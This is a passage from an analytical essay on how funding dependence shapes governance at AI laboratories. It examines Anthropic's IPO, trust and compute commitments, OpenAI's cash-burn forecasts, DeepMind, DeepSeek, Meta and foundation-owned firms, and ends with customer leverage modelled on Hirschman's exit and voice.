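Investors have almost certainly lost the power to remove the trust on their own. They would still have it only if a clause counted Class A votes separately, which would fit badly with the S-1's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. The exact majority is less certain because it comes from the October filing, which Anthropic amended before the sale.

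Insiders now seem to hold the power investors once had to dismiss Anthropic's trustees. These insiders gain and lose money along with investors, although many of them also joined the company because of its mission. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but each would still keep about $4 billion worth. Employees also hold shares.

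### Revenue and cash

Anthropic had $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $16.3 billion that Rijo's news site, PPC Land, reported for the first half. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the quarter, which would mean a profit of about $1.8 billion, compared with a small operating loss under ordinary accounting rules. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, often including the shares a company gives its staff.

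Anthropic's positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half may not deduct spending on long-lived assets, but it still means customers were covering most or all of the company's current bills. The expectation that Anthropic will burn billions in its first years as a public company is therefore about future spending it has already agreed to.

The public offering raised $93.5 billion, Anthropic (2026) announced at closing. News reports had put it at $81.3 billion when the shares were priced, before the banks used their full option to buy more shares. About $2 billion of the total went to existing shareholders who sold stock. Anthropic received the remaining $91.6 billion, plus $26 billion from the private sale, and expects to keep about $117 billion after fees.

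Some of this money had already been promised. Google bought roughly $10 billion of shares, which reduced its remaining commitment to Anthropic from $20 billion to $10 billion. The chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock in stages and paid $2.5 billion of it early. According to Zinner, the sale turned $12.5 billion of conditional finance into cash. The remaining sum, about $104.5 billion, was new money.

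The conversion also reduced Google's and AMD's leverage. Before the sale, they could have withheld this $12.5 billion if Anthropic had not met their conditions, but they cannot take it back now.

### What the cash covers

Most of Anthropic's commitments are for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes the total from the November amendment to the S-1. The article lists $70.7 billion as due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion as due before the end of 2030. The table is based on the assumption that the $451.6 billion includes the $70.7 billion.

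| Period | Commitments ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

The money from the share sale covers the first year's commitments with about $46 billion left over. Anthropic's commitments then rise to about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, which is roughly the amount raised by the largest share sale in history.

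Adding the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted before the sale brings Anthropic's cash to about $248 billion, but Phillips expected closer to $200 billion. The next table uses both estimates. Its last line shows a hypothetical case in which revenue from customers covers salaries and everything else except the commitments.

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash after the sale | $200 billion | $248 billion |
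| Left after the first year's commitments | $129 billion | $177 billion |
| Still to find by the end of 2030 | $252 billion | $204 billion |
| When the cash would run out | November 2028 | April 2029 |

Even on this pessimistic assumption, Anthropic would not need another investor for about two years, which is a degree of protection from funders that few companies have.

More realistically, customers would pay for some of the computing. If revenue stayed at $16.8 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $286 billion. Together with its cash, that would cover all the commitments due by then and leave between $34 billion and $82 billion, or about $8 billion to $19 billion a year, for salaries and all other costs. That would be tight for a company of Anthropic's size. If revenue were twice as high, more than $300 billion would remain, and Anthropic could meet its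 existing commitments without raising more money.

Revenue could also fall. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these fixed obligations with customers who can leave at any time. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has ordered, so new commitments could make it need investors again sooner.

### Refusing to buy again

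A shareholder who sells Anthropic stock takes no money out of the company, because another investor pays for it. Investors as a group can withhold money only when Anthropic offers new shares or tries to borrow. They have little leverage today because Anthropic has at least two years of cash, so it can wait out a refusal or sell to someone else. They would have more if Anthropic decided to order much more computing, since it would then want money by a certain date.

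Suppliers are in a different position because Anthropic's plans already include some of their financing. Google's remaining $10 billion, AMD's $2.5 billion and up to $42 billion from the chipmaker Broadcom total up to $54.5 billion, about a quarter of Anthropic's cash. Amazon has also promised money. Each of these suppliers has attached conditions, so Anthropic could lose some of the financing without anyone deciding to punish it.

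### Conditions on finance

Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to missing one. A condition like this could affect a safety decision even though it does not mention safety.

Suppose a supplier has promised $10 billion to Tern, the invented AI laboratory that would lose $12 billion by delaying a model for six months. Tern will receive the money once its annual revenue reaches $60 billion, and it expects to reach $65 billion. The delay would cut revenue by at least $12 billion, so Tern would miss the target and be $22 billion short instead of $12 billion, at least until sales recovered. The condition would give Tern's board another reason to avoid the delay, even if the supplier didn't object to it or know about it.

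Some investment in Anthropic depends on delivery milestones. AMD agreed to buy Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and Amazon tied some of its money to units of computing capacity. AMD paid $2.5 billion early, so Anthropic will receive no more money from these milestones until it passes the first $2.5 billion worth.

Under these terms, Anthropic receives more money if it expands with a particular supplier's equipment and less if it slows down or switches to another chip. But a milestone can also slip because the supplier delivers late, and a payment withheld for that reason would not be evidence of pressure on Anthropic's board. A delivery milestone, unlike a revenue target, would not by itself penalize Anthropic for holding back a finished model, because the company could install the chips on time and use them for more testing.

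### Unpaid rent

Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent. Instead of paying the quarterly rent, Anthropic gives Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later, so it never receives the loan as cash. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt.

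If Anthropic paid $10 billion of rent with notes and settled them after three years, it would owe about $13.1 billion at the normal rate and $14.7 billion at the higher rate that a breach would trigger. The extra $1.6 billion is small compared with its cash. The restriction on how it can use the loan matters more, because Anthropic cannot spend Broadcom's money on salaries, safety research or another company's chips.

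Suppliers also have contractual rights if Anthropic fails to pay its rent. A company that leases out equipment can usually demand what it is owed, end the lease and take the equipment back. Investors in a software company have nothing comparable, since they cannot repossess the product. An AI company that lost its chips could no longer serve its customers and would lose the revenue it needed to pay its other suppliers.

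Anthropic can avoid this by paying on time, so the threat is remote while it has $200 billion in the bank. The threat would become serious only if sales fell short of expectations for a long period. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November, which gives it a reason not to ruin the company over a missed payment.

### A falling share price

The founders keep 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues, so they cannot lose control because of a low share price. But a low price does make raising money more expensive. At a market value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise $50 billion by selling new shares equal to about 3% of the enlarged company. At $500 billion, it would have to sell about 9% to raise the same sum, leaving existing holders a smaller share of any future profit.

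Staff pay is more sensitive to the share price, because Anthropic must keep paying employees even when it doesn't need to raise money. At $83 a share, 10,000 shares are worth $830,000. If the price halved, Anthropic would have to give an engineer 20,000 shares, or make up the difference in cash, to keep the pay the same. Otherwise the engineer might join a rival. OpenAI's crisis showed how quickly employees with valuable shares can turn against directors who put that value at risk.

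Rijo reports that Anthropic's new Class E shares disappear if an employee goes to work for a competitor. The shares carry no claim on profits, so an employee who loses them gives up influence but no money. They are unlikely to keep many people at the company if its ordinary stock collapses.

Public investors can exert this pressure without organizing. If thousands of them separately decide that a delay will hurt profits and sell, the price falls. But the price also moves for many other reasons. Anthropic's shares rose well above the offer price on their first day, then fell back to near $83 on the second before closing at $88.91. A director could not have learned much about investors' views on safety from those two days of trading.

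Owning shares could influence founders and employees more than it does the trustees, who have no financial stake. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, investors' views could reach the trust through people who watch the share price.

### What would count as pressure

Zinner points out that a supplier's right to withhold money under these contracts is not evidence that it has used that right to pressure Anthropic. Amazon's and Google's large stakes are likewise not evidence that either company has used its stake this way.

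A trial made OpenAI's private messages public, but none has done so for Anthropic, so outsiders can read parts of the contracts but not the conversations between the companies. An email from Google that mentioned its remaining $10 billion while discussing a release date would be strong evidence of leverage.

The S-1 offers a weaker clue. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety to make the company sound normal. If so, Anthropic was anticipating what investors want to hear. But lawyers write such documents cautiously, and the filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The way a company describes itself to investors is also poor evidence of how it will treat a dangerous model.

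### Buyers who did not ask for control

Investors competed to buy Anthropic's shares even though they had been told plainly that their votes would not change the result of an election. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, reports that the shares sold above the price range Anthropic had suggested and that the sale was larger than that of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. If funders could use Anthropic's need for money to obtain control, this sale was their opportunity, but they accepted the structure and paid more than the suggested price.

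Earlier investors had even more reason to resist, because they had a director of their own and, by most accounts, the power to end the trust if enough of them agreed. They gave up the director and almost certainly that power as well. Two charities that hold voting stock have also given Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their shares.

The seven companies in the private sale are weaker examples. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Micron and TSMC's investment arm bought shares without ordinary votes, but five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing, directly or through partners. They could profit from its growth through those sales, and some had contracts that gave them rights their shares lacked. The $93.5 billion public offering is better evidence because ordinary buyers had neither of these benefits.

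SpaceX had also found buyers for shares in a company that its founder controls. The two companies are not exceptional. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among the technology companies, 15 of 31 did.

Investors may have good reasons to accept weak votes. Technology companies with several classes of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not prove that weak shareholder votes improve a company, because founders with the best prospects may be the most able to keep control, as Aghion and Bolton's model would predict. But an investor who wants a stake in the next such company has little reason to insist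 on votes.

The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that a company in need of money must give its funders control. Anthropic expected to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, yet it raised a record sum while reducing investors' formal powers. Many investors wanted the same shares, so each was easy to replace.

### If capital becomes scarce

A defender of the argument can reply that Anthropic got these terms because capital was plentiful, and that the investors who waived control in 2026 would demand it if the company came back for money in a bad year.

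If buyers accept weak votes only while such investments are going well, as the reply suggests, a disappointing sale should make the next company's terms harder. SpaceX sold its shares at $135, but by July 23, 2026 they had closed at $118.24, about 12% lower, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Four months later, Anthropic still sold even more stock with very little control attached. A 12% fall is mild, though, and does not amount to a shortage of money.

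Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) went further in June, calling Anthropic one of the few companies that could go public "in any market at any time". If that is true, market conditions matter less than the company's own prospects. But Anthropic then sold its shares in a strong market, so the terms it could get in a weak one are untested. The jump in companies with several share classes fits the reply, since technology companies raised money easily in 2025, but it also fits the simpler explanation that more founders asked for that structure.

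Buyers cannot revise a bargain they have already made, even if they would be less generous in a bad year. Those who bought Class A shares cannot demand stronger votes when the market turns, and new stock cannot dilute the founders' share. Anthropic also keeps the cash it raised in one good market, which is enough for about two years without having to ask investors for anything, so the effects of plentiful capital will outlast that market. The reply is wrong to the extent that it implies investors will regain power as soon as prices fall.

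The reply is stronger when a company has used up its savings. The Class F share protects the founders from being outvoted by investors, but it cannot stop them from agreeing to new terms. A rescuer could demand board seats, vetoes over spending or a change in the trust's powers in exchange for new money. MPower's lenders obtained a board majority this way. The trustees could refuse to give up their powers, but if Mowshowitz's reading is right, the founders and employees could overrule them.

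Someone Fortune interviewed in June described a similar possibility at OpenAI. He said that if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement. This is only a prediction, but the reply would gain support if a company tried to raise money, buyers objected to its mission guardian, and the company weakened the guardian to complete the sale.

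Anthropic's suppliers would have leverage even before such a renegotiation. If Anthropic's sales fell well short of its plans, it could miss Google's revenue targets and lose access to $10 billion at about the time other investors became reluctant. It would have more reason to pay Broadcom with notes at 9%, and rent that is easy to pay today would become a larger share of its spending. A falling share price would also make new capital and staff more expensive. These pressures would leave the trust's directors with fewer choices even if no one voted against the trust.

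## When a company no longer needs outside money

Anthropic could refuse every investor for about two years, but only because earlier investments had already given it enough cash. A company is more securely independent if its customers pay for everything it plans to do. It can still need new investors after reaching a profitable quarter, positive cash flow from operations, and positive free cash flow, although these milestones are often treated as independence.

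### Four tests

In the year described earlier, Larkspur, the fictional translation company, had a $3 million profit and $5 million of operating cash flow, but it burned $35 million because it bought servers.

Suppose Larkspur buys no servers the next year and nothing else changes. Its free cash flow is now positive, at $5 million, and its savings rise from $45 million to $50 million. But it has signed a contract to rent computing for $25 million a year over the following three years, and its $20 million bank loan falls due in the third year. If the business keeps bringing in $5 million a year, Larkspur will have $65 million to meet $95 million of payments. It must find another $30 million from investors, lenders or new customers.

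| Test | Larkspur's result | What the test leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profitable quarter | Passes | Late-paying customers and most of the price of new equipment |
| Positive operating cash flow | Passes | Spending on long-lived assets |
| Positive free cash flow | Passes in the second year | Debts and purchase commitments that fall due later |
| All commitments met without new finance | Fails by $30 million | Plans the company has not yet made |

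A company no longer needs outside money if the following holds at every date in its plans, adding up receipts and payments to that date:

cash in hand + receipts from customers − operating costs − planned investment − debts and purchase commitments due ≥ 0

A company stops depending on investors only when it passes this test, because the test includes every payment for which it might need outside money. The company must pass at every point, since one that runs out of cash in March cannot wait for money that arrives in December. A company that would pass without its savings is self-sustaining, while one that needs them to pass is independent only until they run out.

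The payments in this formula are mostly fixed by contract, while the receipts are a forecast. Larkspur would pass the test if hospitals paid it an extra $10 million a year, and an optimistic director could assume that they will. A cautious version of the test holds revenue at its present level.

The point at which a company no longer needs outside money also moves whenever it orders more computing. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A presentation five months later put computing and infrastructure at $856 billion, though the two categories may not match exactly. Over roughly the same months, OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn to 2030 fell from $305 billion to $278 billion, because partners were to finance much of the building. OpenAI therefore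 moved closer to positive free cash flow while its plans came to rely more on other companies' money.

Competition makes it hard for an AI company to stop spending on the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that costs at the frontier grow by a factor of between 2 and 3.5 each year, and describes a race in which no laboratory has a lasting advantage. Suppose Tern, the invented AI laboratory, has $60 billion a year left after its other costs and spends $40 billion of it on staying at the frontier. If the $60 billion doubles every year and the cost of the frontier grows by a factor of 2.5, Tern still has a surplus of $20 billion after one year (120 − 100), but a deficit of $10 billion after two (240 − 250). Tern could keep its independence by accepting second place, but its customers might then leave.

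### OpenAI's moving forecasts

OpenAI's results for 2025 differ widely by measure. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, found a loss of about $38.5 billion in the audited accounts. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) put the loss at $21 billion, roughly the gap between $34 billion of spending and $13.07 billion of revenue. Yet OpenAI burned only about $8 billion of cash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). Using the audited loss to judge how soon OpenAI would need investors would have overstated its need nearly fivefold.

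OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). The table compares these figures with three earlier sets of forecasts that The Decoder compiled from reporting by The Information, a technology news site.

| Year | Early 2025 forecast ($ billion) | Late 2025 forecast ($ billion) | Early 2026 forecast ($ billion) | December 2026 figure ($ billion) |
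| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 (result) | |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | |

OpenAI's cash burn forecasts were close for 2025 but far too low for 2026, because it underestimated its costs. Its 2026 revenue is on course for $35 billion, more than the $30 billion forecast reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025). The Decoder reports that in 2025 OpenAI already had to buy expensive computing at short notice because demand exceeded its expectations. Gaining customers therefore raised OpenAI's revenue but did not reduce its need for outside money.

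The early 2025 forecast had OpenAI generating a total of $14 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030. The next two forecasts had it burning $69 billion and then $179 billion over the same period, and by July 2026 the expected burn was $278 billion. However, the forecast for 2030 alone barely changed. A forecast for a year that far off can stay optimistic for a long time because there are no results yet to contradict it.

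In March 2025 OpenAI expected its cash flow to turn positive in 2029, according to Reuters' *OpenAI does not expect to be cash-flow positive until 2029* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that by November the expected date was 2029 or 2030. Since early 2026 it has been 2030. Although the date has moved by only one year, the cash OpenAI expects to need before then has risen by almost $300 billion.

OpenAI fails all four tests on the latest figures. According to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its free cash flow is deeply negative. Its operating cash flow almost certainly is too, because it rents most of its computing.

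OpenAI's computing commitments are the hardest test of whether it can do without outside money. *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts them at $750 billion through 2030. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, gives OpenAI's expected revenue from 2026 to 2030 as about $840 billion. If both figures hold, computing contracts would absorb almost nine-tenths of five years' revenue and leave about $90 billion for staff and everything else.

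The revenue forecast is ambitious. OpenAI expects $105 billion in 2027, three times this year's figure. But its annualized sales held at about $50 billion from September through November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If sales rose steadily from that pace, they would have to reach about $160 billion a year by December 2027 to average $105 billion for the year. A 20% shortfall would reduce 2027 revenue by $21 billion and could raise OpenAI's burn that year from $40 billion to $61 billion, unless it cut spending.

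OpenAI is not about to run out of money. It ended 2025 with roughly $40 billion and completed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, and *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports another $11 billion in November. If investors had paid all of this by the end of 2026, OpenAI would have about $128 billion left after that year's burn and $88 billion a year later. The $85 billion it once expected to burn in 2028 would use up nearly all the rest. 鲍's summary similarly estimates that the March money could run out as early as 2028.

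But OpenAI is already finding investors harder to persuade. Dina reports that OpenAI has given them more time to complete a reduced round of $20 billion, and that it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. It has also postponed its public share sale until 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). Each hesitant investor is now harder to replace than in early 2026, so by Emerson's definition each has more power. If the argument about investor dependence is right, funders should be more likely to ask OpenAI for control rights now than when it had more offers than it needed.

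### Managers with spare cash

If a company passes the commitments test, its investors lose the power to refuse it money, but that power doesn't automatically go to whoever guards the company's mission. The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers gain it.

Jensen used "free cash flow" to mean the cash left over once a company has paid for every project worth more than it costs. This section calls it spare cash. Shareholders want it paid out to them, but managers would rather keep it. A larger company brings managers more power and often more pay, and paying the cash out would force them to go back to investors, who would examine their plans. Jensen therefore expected managers with spare cash to spend it on poor projects and unwise takeovers.

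Jensen's main example was the US oil industry. Oil prices rose about tenfold in the 1970s, leaving the companies with far more cash than they could profitably spend on drilling. They kept exploring even though the average return was below what investors could earn elsewhere, and they bought businesses they did not understand. Mobil bought the owner of a department store chain, and Exxon moved into office equipment. Jensen also cited a study by McConnell and Muscarella, which found that between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration. This finding supports his reading better than the failed takeovers do, because every industry has some failed takeovers.

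Jensen's remedy was debt, which commits future cash before managers can spend it. Managers can promise a dividend and later cut it, but a company that misses an interest payment can end up in court. A computing contract that runs to 2030 similarly commits future cash, but to a supplier instead of an investor. Jensen thought debt mattered less for fast-growing companies with good projects and no spare cash, because they had to return to investors regularly anyway, and OpenAI fits that description today.

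Jensen treated shareholders' wealth as the only goal, so he counted all spending that did not serve it as waste. A mission guardian might consider a year of unprofitable safety research a good use of spare cash. Jensen's theory still applies to the question of who decides how the cash is spent. Managers control it and could spend it on safety research or on a chain of department stores, and only someone with legal power over them can make them choose one over the other.

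### Meta's advertising money

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops its own AI models, the chief executive also holds legal power over the company. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, owns roughly 13% of Meta but casts about 61% of the votes because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's business brought in $115.8 billion of cash in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising. According to its annual results, the company spent $72.2 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets, leaving free cash flow of $43.6 billion.

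Outside investors tested Mark Zuckerberg's independence in 2022, when Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value. In October, Altimeter, an investment firm that held Meta shares, published a letter asking the company to cut staff costs by a fifth and limit spending on the metaverse, his virtual-worlds project, to $5 billion a year. Two weeks later Meta dismissed 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff. But its metaverse division lost $13.7 billion that year, $16.1 billion in 2023 and about $19 billion in 2025.

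Zuckerberg gave investors the savings he could accept and kept the metaverse project he cared about. The layoffs may not have been a concession, since advertising sales were falling and other technology companies were also laying off staff. Investors could sell their shares, but they could not outvote him or cut off the company's money. Jensen would call the metaverse a textbook case of a manager spending spare cash on a poor investment, but it might still pay off. The same freedom would let a founder spend as heavily on a safety program that investors disliked.

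Even Meta may not remain able to fund itself. In October 2025 it sold $30 billion of bonds, and in January 2026 it planned to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion on long-lived assets that year. The lower figure is almost exactly the cash its business generated in 2025. Lenders could not demand votes from Zuckerberg and had nothing to gain by refusing a company with such large profits, so he gave up little control by borrowing. A company with no profits that borrowed as much would give its lenders much more power over it.

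### DeepMind and its parent

A laboratory can also get its money from a rich parent company. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (Olson, 2021) reports that DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a separate legal structure similar to a nonprofit's. They argued that a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021.

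DeepMind had no independent income to bargain with. Its UK accounts show that it lost about £477 million in 2019 and that the Google group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. In 2020 it reported its first profit, about £44 million, after its revenue tripled to £826 million. That revenue came from other companies in the group, so Google largely decided whether DeepMind made a profit by choosing how much to pay it. A laboratory in this position can become profitable while still depending on its parent for money.

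By Emerson's definition, DeepMind was more dependent than OpenAI has ever been. It had one funder and could not seek another without that funder's permission. But the effect of money can't be separated from the effect of law in this case, because Google also owned DeepMind outright and could have refused it autonomy even if it had cost Google nothing. DeepMind's scientists had some leverage because they could leave, which gave Google a reason to keep them content while the talks lasted. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the combined laboratory.

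A parent company's wealth also has limits. In June 2026, Axios reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Google could have built less, so this is weak evidence that it depends on investors. But if one of the world's most profitable companies would rather raise money than slow down, a smaller laboratory is unlikely to be able to fund a similar expansion from its sales.

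### DeepSeek takes outside money

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory known for capable models that anyone can download, was long the best example of an AI developer without outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through High-Flyer, the hedge fund where he had made his money. Because that funding came from trading profits rather than DeepSeek's own customers, the laboratory was never self-sustaining in the sense used here. It depended on High-Flyer, but Liang owned the fund and ran the laboratory, so nobody outside could set conditions.

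That arrangement ended in June 2026, when DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round at more than $7 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Liang supplied a controlling share of the money himself, and the largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told prospective investors he remained committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. So he announced his terms before taking their money, much as Anthropic did.

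A second round, in October, raised nearly $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Company records list Tencent and CATL again, along with the telephone operators China Mobile and China Telecom, as investors in a partnership set up for the round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). DeepSeek had not published the terms by late November, so outsiders cannot tell what rights the investors received.

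DeepSeek had no outside investors, then raised about $23 billion, including Liang's own money, in roughly five months. A hedge fund's profits had been enough until the cost of computing outgrew them, which clearly shows how the AI race can raise the amount a company needs to do without outside money. DeepSeek's state-backed investors may care more about national self-reliance than profit, and the Chinese state can put pressure on the company whether or not it owns a share.

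### Companies that foundations own

If managers gain freedom when investors can no longer pressure them by refusing to fund the company, a guardian's legal control over managers should matter more at a company that finances itself. One way to test this claim is to look at Northern Europe, where charitable foundations own some large and profitable businesses.

The German engineering company Bosch separates money from votes much as Anthropic does. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of its shares but has no vote. A trust with almost no claim on profits holds about 93% of the votes. Carl Zeiss, which makes optical equipment, belongs entirely to a foundation that the physicist Ernst Abbe created in 1889 and whose statute forbids it to sell the shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark owns about 28% of the drug company Novo Nordisk but has 77% of the votes.

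McDonnell and Rozenshtein cite the finding that foundation-owned companies perform about as well as others. Steen Thomsen, of Copenhagen Business School, has led much of the research behind it. His *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) compared foundation-owned businesses with family-owned and investor-owned ones among Denmark's 300 largest companies from 1982 to 1992. The foundation-owned companies earned similar profits and financed more of their assets with their own capital. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) reached a similar result on performance for companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange.

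*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) used Danish records to compare how companies behave under different owners. Foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. A foundation-owned company has about a 60% chance of lasting 40 years, according to Danish estimates, compared with about 10% for other companies.

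That gap almost certainly overstates what foundations do for a company. Founders usually give a foundation a business that has already succeeded, while the comparison group includes young companies that were always likely to fail. The low debt has two possible explanations. Foundations may be free to act as they like because their companies need little finance, or they may avoid growth that needs finance in order to stay in control. In the second case, legal control leads to financial independence rather than being strengthened by it.

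Foundation owners give up opportunities to grow. When the Zeiss foundation's other company, the glassmaker Schott, wanted outside investors for its drug-packaging business in 2023, it listed that subsidiary on the stock exchange and kept about 77% of it. This let outsiders finance one business without gaining any say over the parent. An AI laboratory could do the same only if it had a part worth selling separately, but most of its value lies in models that every part uses.

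A company securely controlled by a foundation can still face hard choices. No stock market investor could have forced Bosch to cut jobs, but in September 2025 it announced 13,000 job cuts, mostly in Germany, because its car-parts business's sales were too low and its costs too high.

Novo Nordisk is a more direct test of a guardian's power. The company paid for its growth largely from sales of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, but in 2025 it lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly and its share price fell sharply. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board quickly, while the board wanted a more gradual change. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. The foundation held 77% of the votes, enough to decide the election of a new chair alone, and in November shareholders replaced Lund with Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already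 chaired the foundation and had once run the company.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit directors had as much legal power as Novo Nordisk's foundation, but most of them were gone within days. The contrast fits the claim that control is worth more when a company finances itself, since no one could threaten to withhold funding from Novo Nordisk. But Novo Nordisk's foundation also explained publicly what it wanted, its new chair knew the business well, and nobody offered jobs to the entire staff. Any of these differences could explain much of the contrast.

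The foundation also used its power for a commercial purpose. It thought the board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market for weight-loss drugs, a complaint an ordinary investor might have made. The episode is therefore good evidence that a guardian can control a company that does not need investors, but it is no evidence that the guardian will use that control to put a mission ahead of sales.

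Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) had already identified a risk in double roles like Sørensen's. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, they found that Danish companies performed better when the foundations that owned them kept some distance, for instance by having fewer directors on both boards. They suggest that distance makes a foundation's directors judge the company as an owner would, instead of defending decisions they helped to make. OpenAI's foundation and company boards have almost the same members, so financial independence would free OpenAI's managers from investors without giving them a separate overseer.

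## Dependence on paying customers

A company that funds all its plans from revenue no longer has to win over investors, but it must keep its customers. According to the argument about investor dependence, the power to refuse money then passes to those customers. Most of them want a working product and have no claim on the profits, so they may press for different things than investors would. Their influence depends on how much revenue the company would lose if they left and how easily they could leave.

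### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the standard account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A dissatisfied customer can stop buying, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit costs a company money, but managers have to guess the reason for it. If 10,000 people cancel in a week, the cause could be the price, a slow app or a safety scandal. A customer who complains says what is wrong, but managers can ignore the complaint if they don't expect the customer to leave.

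Hirschman started from a puzzle in Nigeria, where the state railway did not improve even as it lost peanut freight to trucks on routes of about 800 miles. The customers who cared most about good service had left, so the railway no longer heard their complaints. Their leaving did not hurt the managers because the government covered the railway's losses.

Customers of a company that relies partly on investors' money are in a similar position. OpenAI's customers covered a little under half of its costs in the third quarter of 2026. But Nigeria's government paid whether or not anyone used the railway, whereas OpenAI's investors are counting on growth and would probably leave too if customers left in large numbers.

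Hirschman also saw that competition sometimes fails to discipline companies. If every company has the same fault, unhappy customers move from one to another, and each company gains about as many as it loses. Buyers who thought all the leading AI companies tested their models too hastily would have no better supplier to switch to.

### One bank and a million subscribers

Plover, an invented company, sells an AI assistant and has revenue of $960 million a year. One bank pays a quarter of that, $240 million. A million subscribers paying $20 a month provide another $240 million, and thousands of small firms provide the rest. Plover spends 40 cents on computing for every dollar it takes in, so losing the bank would cost it $144 million a year after savings on computing.

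Suppose customers want Plover to pay for an outside safety audit, which would cost $30 million a year.

| | The bank | The subscribers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue per year | $240 million | $240 million |
| Plover's loss if one customer leaves | $144 million | $144 |
| Departures that would cost Plover more than the audit | 1 | 208,334 |
| Customer's cost of switching | $50 million | A few minutes |

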